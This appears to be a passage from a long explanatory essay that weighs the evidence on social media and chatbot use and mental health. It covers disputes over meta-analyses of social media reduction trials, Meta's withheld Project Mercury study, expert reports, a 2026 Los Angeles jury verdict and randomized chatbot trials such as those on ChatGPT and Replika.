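The team began with a pilot of more than 200 pupils at one school, Appleton Academy. In *I only talk to my friends on my phone*, Sheard and Garcia describe limits of one hour a day for the oldest pupils and two hours for the middle year group, while the youngest carried on as normal. One girl preparing for the one-hour limit realised she didn't have some of her friends' phone numbers, because she only contacted them on Snapchat or Instagram.

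The researchers registered the main trial in July 2026, before recruitment began. They planned to enrol the first pupils on 7 September and finish by the end of May 2027. They aim to complete the analysis by the middle of that summer, about a year after the UK government announced its ban for under-16s.

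## The disputed pooling of social media reduction experiments

Most experiments that ask people to cut back on social media are far smaller than the ones Allcott and Gentzkow ran. They average about 200 participants or fewer, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such trials into one estimate.

In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link with Mental Health?* (2024), Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments, counting effects as positive if they suggested that social media was harmful. The average effect was 0.088 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Ferguson concluded that this "undermines causal claims" by Haidt and Twenge that spending less time on social media would improve adolescents' mental health. He also tweeted that cutting back "has NO impact on mental health" and later deleted the tweet, according to After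 Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). In that three-part series, Haidt, Rausch and a collaborator used the same experiments to argue nearly the opposite.

### How a meta-analysis averages trials

A simple average would count a trial of 88 people as much as a trial of 1,661. Meta-analysts therefore give each trial a weight:

weight = 1 / (*v* + τ²)

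Here *v* is the variance that chance adds to the trial's result, and it is smaller in larger trials. The other term, τ², is the variance of the true effects, which statisticians call heterogeneity. It measures how much results would still differ if every trial were enormous.

If every trial measured the same effect, τ² would be zero, and Allcott's 2018 Facebook experiment, with 1,661 people, would get about 20 times as much weight as the 88-person trial. In Ferguson's data τ² is about 0.056, so Allcott's experiment gets less than twice as much weight.

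Matthew Jané, a graduate student who works on meta-analysis, reproduced Ferguson's average in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* (2024). He estimated that real differences between the trials accounted for 77% of the variation in their results, and that 95% of true effects lie between −0.41 and 0.59. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below zero and about 30% are above 0.21, the smallest effect Ferguson considered meaningful. The average could therefore be close to zero even if reducing social media use helped participants in some trials and harmed them in others.

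### Does quitting feel worse before it feels better?

Haidt and Rausch argue that Ferguson combined experiments that have little in common. In twenty of them, researchers asked people to cut down on or quit social media for between one day and ten weeks. In most of the other seven, researchers exposed people to social media for half an hour or less, for example by having them look at their own Facebook page.

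Haidt and Rausch also argue that experiments with short breaks mainly measure withdrawal. The addiction specialist Anna Lembke says that acute withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, irritability and insomnia, peak after a few days and can last for two weeks. If heavy users of social media have similar symptoms, a one-day break would make them feel worse even if a month's break would help. Haidt and Rausch therefore separated the experiments by length. Breaks of two weeks or more had an average effect of 0.20, while breaks of less than a week averaged −0.17.

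Jané objected that they had chosen these groups after seeing the data, had used unweighted averages and had given no confidence intervals. His own weighted estimates were:

- 0.18 for breaks of two weeks or more (95% interval −0.01 to 0.36)
- 0.15 for one-week breaks (−0.10 to 0.41)
- −0.17 for shorter breaks (−0.44 to 0.10)

The first two are almost the same, which is awkward for the idea that withdrawal lasts two weeks.

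Haidt and Rausch revised their article to include weighted averages and intervals, and their estimate for the longer breaks fell to 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26). This interval is narrower than Jané's because he assumed that true effects vary equally in every group. Haidt and Rausch said they had deliberately left out the weights at first because Ferguson had mixed such different outcomes that the data weren't fit for a proper meta-analysis. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), Jané asked why, in that case, they had averaged the data at all. He also said that he thinks social media probably does harm mental health on average, but that these trials are poor evidence of it.

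Jané also showed how much the cut-off matters. If withdrawal can last two weeks, it would be just as reasonable to include only breaks of more than two weeks, and doing so lowered the average to 0.098 (−0.045 to 0.241). However, he listed two trials led by Hunt as lasting one week, though he had classed them as multi-week elsewhere and his opponents list them as lasting three and four weeks. Both trials found sizeable benefits, and including them would raise his average to roughly 0.12 to 0.14, still well below 0.20.

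In the longest trial, reported in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The students switched to messaging apps, spent no less time on their devices overall, and felt no better. Haidt and Rausch say the experiment failed because the students didn't really cut back. But by that standard, the Instagram half of the 2020 election experiment failed too, because its participants also moved to other apps.

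In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (2025), a separate team, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, excluded the seven exposure experiments and split the rest by length. They found an average effect of −0.175 for breaks under a week and 0.156 for longer ones, and suggested that about three weeks might be ideal. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), Jané complained that the team had used another arbitrary cut-off on data already known to contain errors.

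The difference between breaks of a few days and breaks of several weeks is probably not due to chance, since it is about 2.2 standard errors even with Jané's wide intervals. But David Stein, an independent researcher, showed in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* (2024) that the trials also differed in what they measured. Haidt and Rausch later hired him and based much of their critique on his. The table gives Stein's simple averages of Ferguson's effect sizes, with the number of trials in brackets.

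| Length of break | Measured depression or anxiety | Measured only other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One day | No trials | −0.18 (3) |
| About a week | 0.25 (4) | −0.21 (4) |
| Two weeks or more | 0.27 (7) | 0.04 (3) |

Among the trials that measured depression or anxiety, a week's break helped about as much as a longer one. The one-day trials found that people had a slightly worse day, but none measured depression or anxiety in a way that Stein counts as valid, so they can't show whether a short break makes people more depressed.

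A worse day without social media could also come from missing friends rather than from withdrawal. Withdrawal would fade within weeks, but someone might miss her friends for as long as the break lasted. Comparing short trials with long ones can't distinguish between these explanations, because the trials involve different people and different questions. Researchers need to question the same people throughout a long break, as Allcott's team did in 2018, but with enough participants to show a trend.

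### Disputed entries in the spreadsheet

Haidt, Rausch and Stein also checked Ferguson's data. His most negative effect, −0.365, came from an experiment by Lepp and Barkley in which 40 people walked on a treadmill, studied, used social media and sat in a quiet room doing nothing, for half an hour each. Their mood got worse while they used social media, but it got even worse while they sat in the quiet room. Ferguson compared those two activities, so he counted social media as beneficial. Lepp sided with Stein, but Ferguson replied that he was "comfortable with my interpretation", according to After Babel.

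Ferguson's comparison shows how social media compares with boredom, which is not what most people would take from a study of social media and mental health. Stein's replacement isn't much better. He used the 0.27 change in mood from before social media use to after it, which has no comparison condition. Comparing social media with studying would have given a third answer. With Stein's figure, the average becomes 0.106 and the interval just excludes zero (0.002 to 0.210), so this one choice determines whether the overall result is statistically significant.

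Some of the other complaints are easier to judge:

- **A missing effect.** Ferguson entered zero for a two-week trial by Brailovskaia that reported less depression and more life satisfaction. He explained that most of the differences between groups were not significant and that the averages were close after six months. Neither reason justifies entering zero.
- **Inflated sample sizes.** He entered 600 people for a trial that analysed 297, 80 for Lepp and Barkley's 40, and 82 for a comparison that involved 53. All three had negative effects in his data, so the errors gave those results too much weight.
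- **Experiments on something else.** One took away high school students' phones for a school day. Another asked people to post more Facebook updates, without measuring how long they spent on the site.

According to After Babel, the average rose to 0.146 (0.048 to 0.244) when Stein corrected these entries and removed the last two experiments. Ferguson admitted to errors in the sample sizes and promised to check the effect sizes. But he did not provide separate results for depression and anxiety, or say which outcomes he had averaged in each trial, so nobody can fully reproduce his work. In 2026, Haidt and Rausch still quoted 0.088 from the journal version.

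All the errors Stein corrected had pushed the average down. That may reflect Ferguson's expectations, but it may also reflect which errors his critics looked for. In a fairer check, several people would enter the data independently, without knowing how each choice affected the average. Jané started a new meta-analysis with recalculated effect sizes but took down the preliminary results because of concerns about data quality, according to *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*.

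### Larger collections of trials

Newer meta-analyses don't depend on Ferguson's spreadsheet. Of these, Haidt and Rausch most often cite *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. Restricting social media improved well-being by 0.17 SD overall (0.08 to 0.27). In the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch quote its separate results of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for well-being, and conclude that a break of a week or longer "does in fact improve adolescent mental health". But every trial recruited college students or other adults, and the participants' average age was 23. Burnell and colleagues saw "only weak support" for restricting social media.

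A 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, pooled 35 studies with 7,160 participants and found an effect of 0.22 for depression (0.12 to 0.32) and 0.19 for anxiety (0.05 to 0.34). *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled a narrower set of ten trials and found an effect of 0.28. Lemahieu and colleagues pooled only trials in which people quit social media completely and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost.

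These reviews also disagree about duration. In the 2026 preprint, longer breaks helped more with depression. In *Am I Happier Without You?*, Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) found that duration mattered for negative outcomes such as depression and loneliness but not for positive ones. Neither May and colleagues nor Lemahieu and colleagues found a significant effect of duration, and Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect. The reviews draw on many of the same trials, so they don't independently confirm one another.

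One of the more relevant trials recruited 220 people aged 17 to 25 who were already distressed. Davis and Goldfield randomly assigned some of them to limit social media to one hour a day for three weeks, while the rest carried on as usual. Depression, anxiety and fear of missing out decreased in the group that cut back, and sleep improved. The control group accounts for the fact that distressed people often feel better after a few weeks anyway. The trial can't show whether distressed people benefit more than others from cutting back, because everyone in it was distressed.

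### Small trials and missing ones

A meta-analysis will exaggerate an effect if researchers publish successful trials but not unsuccessful ones. May and colleagues found little sign of this. A standard test detected no missing results, and a correction that added one hypothetical missing trial reduced their estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25. With ten trials, though, such checks can easily miss a problem. May and colleagues also had to exclude six studies because too little of their data had been published.

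Stein's count of the published results gives more reason for concern. In 17 studies, 62% of the effects on depression or anxiety were significant improvements. The trials in Burnell's meta-analysis averaged 173 people. If the true effect is 0.19, a simple comparison in a trial that size would be significant only about 24% of the time. Adjusting for people's initial scores makes a trial more sensitive, which could explain some of the gap, and selective publication could explain the rest.

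The largest experiments also found smaller effects. In the 2020 election experiment, which recruited more than six times as many people as Burnell's 32 trials combined, leaving Facebook reduced depression by only 0.04 SD. The results aren't directly comparable, because the election experiment removed only one platform and its control group also took a week off. But the smaller effect is a reason to suspect that 0.2 is too high.

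Pooling also can't remove a bias that the trials share. Most trials compare people who cut back on social media with people who carry on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* points out that such a control group may not account for demand effects. If expecting to feel better adds 0.1 SD to the measured effect in every trial, the pooled average will be 0.1 SD too high, however many trials there are.

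### Correction or search for a result?

| What was pooled | Estimate (95% interval) | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's 27 experiments | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Claims that cutting back helps are undermined |
| Stein's corrected version | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) | Ferguson's conclusion is invalid |
| Burnell and colleagues, all outcomes | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) | Weak support for restricting social media |
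| 2026 preprint, depression | 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32) | Social media has a causal effect on mental health |

These estimates differ much less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ferguson's interval includes both Stein's and Burnell's estimates. In *Researchers agree on a solid consensus in the great "meta-analysis" quarrel*, Males argues that everyone has found "just about no effect". He is right that the numbers are similar, but an average improvement of 0.17 SD could reduce the number of people above a clinical cut-off for depression from 100 to about 73 in every 1,000.

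Some of the splits that produced these numbers are clearly corrections. The effect of using Facebook for half an hour in a laboratory is a different quantity from the effect of giving it up for a month, and this is clear without seeing the results. Separating depression from life satisfaction is also justified, because Haidt and Twenge's claims were mainly about depression and anxiety. However, Stein's average of 0.26 for the trials that measured depression or anxiety doesn't estimate the effect on either, because it still uses Ferguson's blended scores. The later meta-analyses, which analysed depression separately, are better evidence.

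The split by duration is harder to defend. Haidt had written about withdrawal before this dispute, so he didn't invent the idea to rescue his theory. But he had not committed to a cut-off, and the estimate for longer breaks depends on which cut-off is used. The withdrawal theory also allows almost any result to count against social media, because even people feeling worse without it can be taken as a sign that they were dependent on it. To test the withdrawal theory fairly, its supporters would have to say in advance when people should start to feel better and what result would count against it.

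### Planning chatbot trials so that they can be pooled

Chatbot researchers can avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a few things before they run their trials. Statisticians call this a prospective meta-analysis, in which several teams plan the pooling before any of them knows its results.

The teams should first agree when to measure outcomes, for example after one, four and twelve weeks. People who give up a companion chatbot they talk to every night may well feel worse at first. If all the teams measure outcomes at the same times, researchers can see whether that feeling fades, and won't have to choose a cut-off afterwards.

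Chatbot trials also need common comparison conditions. The control group can carry on as usual, but some trials should give it another activity so that both groups are asked to change something. Researchers should analyze trials in which people start using a chatbot separately from trials in which people stop.

Finally, every trial should use the same short questionnaires for a few core outcomes, such as depression, loneliness and time spent with other people. Each team could add its own questions but would report the core outcomes separately and publish the anonymised data. Critics could then check an effect size without having to request the data.

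## Company documents, expert reports and a jury: who decides what is enough

Two people can accept the same estimate, such as a gain of 0.17 SD from cutting back on social media, and still disagree about whether a government should act on it. One wants strong proof of harm before restricting teenagers, while the other wants strong proof of safety before leaving the platforms alone. Better trials won't settle that part of the dispute. Outsiders also can't weigh studies that companies withhold, and for five years Meta withheld one that bore directly on the question.

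### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers planned an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which some people would stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a control group carried on as normal. The researchers would work with the survey firm Nielsen to combine questionnaires with data from the apps and from people's phones. The public learned of the project in November 2025, when lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other platforms quoted internal documents in a court brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

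Meta completed only a pilot, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. An internal presentation from September 2020 reported that they had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased the participants' answers.

Some of Meta's staff were not convinced. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that if Meta kept bad results secret and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful.

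After the brief became public, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, Legal Reader reports. He said that the pilot tested whether the study could do so, and that the study stopped because it couldn't.

Demand effects are a reasonable worry, but they justify improving the design, not withholding the result. Allcott and Gentzkow's election study, which began that autumn with Meta as a partner, used a better design, and Meta had no power to block the results. Even that project was not fully independent. Its outside observer, Michael Wagner, said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that it did not meet his condition that such research should not rely wholly on the company for funding.

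Mercury adds almost nothing to what we know about the size of the effect, because the lawyers gave neither the number of participants nor the size of any difference. If the pilot had 100 people in each group, for example, the margin of error would be almost 0.3 standard deviations either way. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, which introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, describes Mercury as an experiment in which Meta's own researchers concluded that social media harms mental health. A one-week pilot of unknown size is weak support for that conclusion. The direction of the result wasn't new either, because Allcott's team had published a similar finding in 2019.

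The secrecy matters more. In December 2020, US senators asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. The lawyers quote Meta's answer as "No" and call it a lie. The pilot alone doesn't prove that Meta lied, because their account of it doesn't show that teenage girls took part, but the senators would have wanted to know about it.

Other internal figures would have changed the public debate more. According to the brief, a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users found that 3.1% had severe "problematic use" and 55% had a mild form. Meta published the 3.1% figure as an upper bound. A year later, its researchers revised their questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got a figure of 12.5%, which Meta did not publish. By Meta's definition, these people very often felt guilty or out of control about their use,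 and also said it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

However, the documents made public are not a fair sample of Meta's research. The school districts' lawyers picked quotations that helped their clients. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that Meta's own lawyers had reviewed sensitive research at every stage and ruled out some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Some of the internal evidence may also repeat published research. The brief quotes a Meta economist's memo about an experiment in which a month away from Facebook improved well-being, and this sounds very much like the experiment Allcott's team had published the year before.

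### The same gap in the evidence, opposite advice

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory called *Social media and youth mental health*. He found too little evidence to conclude that social media was safe enough for children, and urged policymakers to limit their access further. That December the National Academies released *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024). Zuckerberg later cited this report in the Senate for its finding that research did not show an effect at the population level. Its committee warned against strict age limits. *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health* (Lowry, 2023) reported that the committee instead wanted industry-wide standards for design, transparency and the use of data.

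Both findings can be true. Ferguson's pooled estimate of the effect of cutting back on social media had an interval from about −0.02 to 0.20 SD. That interval wouldn't satisfy someone who demands proof of harm, because it includes zero, or someone who demands proof of safety, because it includes 0.20.

The Surgeon General argued that children don't have "the luxury of waiting years" for the full evidence, which is a judgement about who should bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Techdirt's *A Deeper Look At The Surgeon General’s Report* objects that the details of the advisory don't support this argument, but no details could support a judgement of that kind.

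*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared these two documents with the American Psychological Association's (APA) health advisories of 2023 and 2024. Together, the three organisations cited 617 different journal articles. Only four (0.6%) were cited by all three, and 24 by more than one.

The 0.6% overlap is low partly because the reviews cited very different numbers of journal articles. The Surgeon General cited 64 and the National Academies 527, so the overlap could not have been much above 10% even if the other two had cited everything he did. Still, four shared articles out of a possible 64 is very few for organisations reviewing the same subject within 18 months.

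Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the organisations cited similar kinds of studies, only 17% of which used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim. They therefore attribute the different conclusions mainly to how each organisation interpreted and presented the research. The APA, for example, supported a claim about the risks of infinite scrolling by citing a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers, which did not cover social media. The National Academies were the most careful about limitations and contrary findings.

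This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski classified studies by method and topic, not by what they found, so two organisations could cite the same proportion of experiments but choose ones with opposite results. Przybylski is also a party to the dispute.

Their advice on writing such reports is sound whichever side one takes. They recommend that organisations:

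- check that each cited study supports the claim attached to it
- describe who was studied and how
- state the limitations, including how small the effects are
- discuss findings that point the other way
- match the strength of the language to the strength of the evidence
- explain how they chose the studies and who paid for the work.

They also suggest the less common steps of recruiting authors who disagree with each other and having them state what evidence would change their conclusions.

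In 2025 the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro led a survey in which more than 120 researchers rated 26 claims about smartphones, social media and adolescent mental health, and helped revise the wording. More than 90% accepted several of the revised statements, including that social media use among girls may be associated with body dissatisfaction. They regarded the evidence for age limits and school phone bans as preliminary. Haidt and Rausch wrote on After Babel that the survey showed that most experts share concerns about phones and social media.

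Researchers chose whether to take part in the survey, so the panel may not represent the field. Nearly everyone can also agree that social media "may be associated" with something, including people who think the association is not causal. The survey is better evidence that concern is widespread among researchers than that they agree about causation.

### How sure is sure enough?

In their World Happiness Report chapter, Haidt and Rausch ask readers to act as a jury in a civil trial and decide on the "preponderance of the evidence", meaning whether social media is more likely unsafe than safe. They reject the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because it exists to avoid convicting an innocent person, which is an especially bad error. In their view, wrongly concluding that social media is unsafe would mainly make children wait until 16 for an account, while the opposite error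 would leave millions exposed to mental illness, self-harm and abuse.

This reasoning doesn't actually lead to the civil standard. Let *B* be what a restriction would gain if social media is harmful, and *C* what it would cost if social media is not. Restricting is the better bet when the probability of harm is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If failing to act on a real harm is as bad as restricting a harmless product, action is justified once harm is more than 50% likely, which is the civil standard of proof. If failing to act is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Haidt and Rausch believe that failing to act on a real harm would be catastrophic and that restricting a harmless product would be a minor error, so by their own account they should need a probability well below 50%. Someone who thinks a ban would do serious damage should demand more.

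So the downsides of restricting social media matter a great deal, and Haidt and Rausch treat them lightly. They cite a Pew survey in which 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. They set this aside because many teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. That may be fair when deciding whether to call a product safe, but not when deciding whether to take it away, because teenagers would lose those benefits. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski cite experts who warn that strict age limits could leave the causes of harm unaddressed while hurting young people who depend on online connections.

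The gain also depends on how well the restriction works. Suppose the threshold would be 10% for a ban that everyone obeyed, but the real ban prevents only 15% of the harm. If it costs just as much, the threshold rises to about 43%. A ban that few people obey would probably cost less, which would lower the threshold. So evidence about harm alone can't justify a particular law.

Haidt and Rausch's case also relies heavily on testimony. Three of their seven lines of evidence are statements from young people, the adults around them and company insiders. Helliwell and colleagues, who edited the World Happiness Report, say they invited the two, as leading critics of social media, to set out their case. The editors themselves conclude more cautiously that heavy users are at risk, especially in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

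Testimony is good evidence of direct harms. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, and a girl doesn't need a control group to know that a stranger asked her for nude photographs. Testimony is weaker evidence that Instagram caused a girl's depression, because neither she nor her therapist can observe how she would have felt without the app. In a Meta survey of more than 1,000 clinicians, 78% said social media makes depressive disorders worse, but clinicians rarely see teenagers who use the same apps and are well. Their answers are a good reason to run a trial, but we can't use the 78% figure to estimate the size of the effect.

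### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026 a jury ruled on some of these questions. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively since she was a small child and blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm and that both had failed to warn of the risks.

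The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, and Google's share, as the owner of YouTube, was $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026). The trial was a test case for thousands of similar lawsuits in California. Both companies said they would appeal.

In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, and the jury only has to find that it was more likely than not a substantial factor. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Even if that is true, an app could still be a substantial factor,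 because a harm can have several.

Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. This higher standard of proof applies to the companies' conduct, not to whether they caused Kaley's illness. One juror said the jury had wanted the companies "to feel it", which is a legitimate purpose of punitive damages but is unrelated to measuring an effect.

A jury can be right that an app harmed one teenager even if the app's average effect is zero. Suppose the app makes 20 teenagers in 1,000 depressed and prevents depression in 20 others. The overall rate of depression doesn't change, so even a perfect randomized trial would find no average effect.

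Averages are also a poor guide to any one case. If an app raises the number of depressed teenagers from 100 to 111 in every 1,000 and protects nobody, it causes 11 of the 111 cases. A jury that knew only this would have to reject every claim, since each plaintiff would have about a 10% chance of being one of the 11. But if social media caused all of the 2.65-fold difference in depression between heavy and light users among girls in the Millennium Cohort, it would account for about 62% of the heavy users' cases, and a typical claim would succeed. Real juries also hear about the plaintiff's own life, and may learn much more from that than from either number.

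The verdict therefore tells us little about the average teenager, because Kaley was not a random user and the jury didn't have to estimate how much better off she would have been without the apps. It still matters for product safety, since a product can be unsafe without changing average mental health. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, and that harm hardly depends on average effects.

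### Agreeing on the rules before the results

Chatbot companies, too, run experiments on their users, and they should register those experiments publicly before recruiting anyone. A register entry for Mercury would have listed the outcomes and what result would count as a failed pilot. Stone's explanation would then be easy to check. Companies should register pilots as well as full trials, and commit to publishing by a fixed date, even if they stop a study early. Registration would at least show which studies exist, though it wouldn't give outside researchers access to company data.

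Regulators should decide in advance what evidence would justify which measure. A warning to users does little harm if the product turns out to be safe, so a few well-documented cases might be enough to justify one. Banning companion chatbots for everyone under 18 would be a much greater loss to a lonely teenager, so a government considering a ban could require trials or natural experiments showing a harm of a stated size, and evidence that the ban would reduce use. Lawsuits over chatbots are already under way, and juries will decide them case by case whether or not anyone has agreed on such thresholds.

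Regulators should also state what result would lead them to lift a restriction. If they act on a 10% chance of harm, they should expect to be wrong most of the time.

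## Trials that gave people a chatbot for several weeks

Most experiments on social media take it away from people who already use it. Chatbots are new enough that researchers can also run adoption experiments, in which they assign people to start using a chatbot or to use it in a set way. Several teams have done this, usually for a few weeks.

The most widely reported of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about anything, a daily personal prompt or a daily non-personal prompt. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional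 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The revised version of the paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of any of the assigned conditions.

Seven months earlier, Nolan (2025) had written in Fortune that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users more lonely", because people who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less, while *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had reported that using ChatGPT was associated with reduced loneliness. Both statements have some basis in the data, but neither is about a comparison that the researchers randomised.

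### How heavier users can look lonelier

Fang and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes a day and let people decide how much longer to talk. To see why that matters, suppose 160 people take part in a similar trial, half using voice and half text, and ChatGPT has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

In each group of 80, half the people have a bad month because, say, a partner moves out or a close friend changes jobs. They finish with a loneliness score of 44, and everyone else finishes with 40. People having a bad month also have more empty evenings, so 30 of those 40 become heavy users, compared with 10 of the other 40.

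| Average loneliness at the end | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice group | 43 | 41 | 42 |
| Text group | 43 | 41 | 42 |

The random assignment has worked, and the voice and text groups both average 42. But the heavy users are 2 points lonelier than the light users, because three-quarters of the heavy users had a bad month and only a quarter of the light users did. This is ordinary confounding. Random assignment prevents it only in the comparison between voice and text, because people were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use.

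Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start wouldn't help in this example, because the partner moved out after the first survey. Comparing voice with text among heavy users only doesn't help either, because the groups are no longer random once the analysis depends on how much people chose to talk. OpenAI reported in its summary of the trial that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, "especially with heavy usage". But the people who choose to spend an hour a day on a non-personal topic may differ from those who choose to spend it on their feelings.

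OpenAI's summary calls the correlations with heavy use "not causal". In an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, said the team was wary of readers concluding that using the chatbot more will necessarily have negative consequences. Heavy use may still be harmful, but this trial's evidence for that is no stronger than a survey of 981 ChatGPT users would be.

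### Nobody went without ChatGPT

The more cheerful headline has a different flaw, which is that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but nobody knows whether they would have fallen without it. Loneliness may change with the season, and some people join a study when they feel especially lonely and would have felt better a month later anyway.

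*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, shows how much a control group can matter. In one experiment, people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. According to the usability site UX Tigers, their loneliness fell by about 17 points, but it also fell by 10 points in a control group that only answered daily questionnaires. The researchers thought people in the control group felt that somebody cared about how they were doing. The chatbot itself therefore accounted for about 7 points, and without a control group its effect would have looked more than twice as large.

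The missing group also limits what the null results in Fang's trial can show. If text, neutral voice and engaging voice all made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would show no difference. With about 327 people for each way of talking to ChatGPT, a simple comparison of two of them has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for initial loneliness. That is several times the effect of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks, so the trial could have missed differences that would matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

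### Replika or the crossword

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group without a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 183 American online survey workers aged 18 to 72 to two groups for 21 days. One group texted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day, and the other played the New York Times's Wordle, Connections and Mini Crossword daily.

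The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays members of the public to take part in research. Both tasks involve typing alone on a phone or computer, so comparing them isolates what a simulated friend adds.

Over the three weeks, loneliness and social health (measured with a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and support) did not differ significantly between the Replika group and the word-game group. But only 155 people finished, 78 of them in the Replika group. With groups that small, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would extend about 0.3 SD in each direction. The trial makes a large effect unlikely, but almost all the effect sizes that people argue about for social media remain possible.

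The groups differed on only one measure. After one and two weeks, the Replika users more often said that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale after the first week against 1.46 for the players. By day 21 the groups no longer differed. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with others. Talking to Replika may make people want friends, which would be a benefit, or it may leave them feeling short of company, which would be a harm. The difference could also be due to chance, because testing five measures at three follow-up surveys would produce nearly one such difference on average even if Replika had no effect.

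Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a second finding. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). They conclude that seeing the chatbot as humanlike is a key step by which it affects people's social lives. However, they didn't randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so the finding has the same weakness as the comparison of heavy and light ChatGPT users. People who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games also said that the games had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.33). Seeing a word game as humanlike is unlikely to affect anyone's relationships, so some participants probably just gave higher ratings to everything. Seeing Replika as humanlike also made no detectable difference on the social health questionnaire, which didn't ask people to judge Replika's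 influence.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had carried on playing, while only 22% of the Replika users had carried on chatting. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots become hard to give up for nearly everyone who tries them. It is much weaker evidence about people who download Replika because they want a companion. The researchers had also asked participants, for their own security, not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which ruled out many of the conversations that might create a bond.

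### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many are making new friends. For two weeks, some texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot the team designed to be as supportive as possible. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

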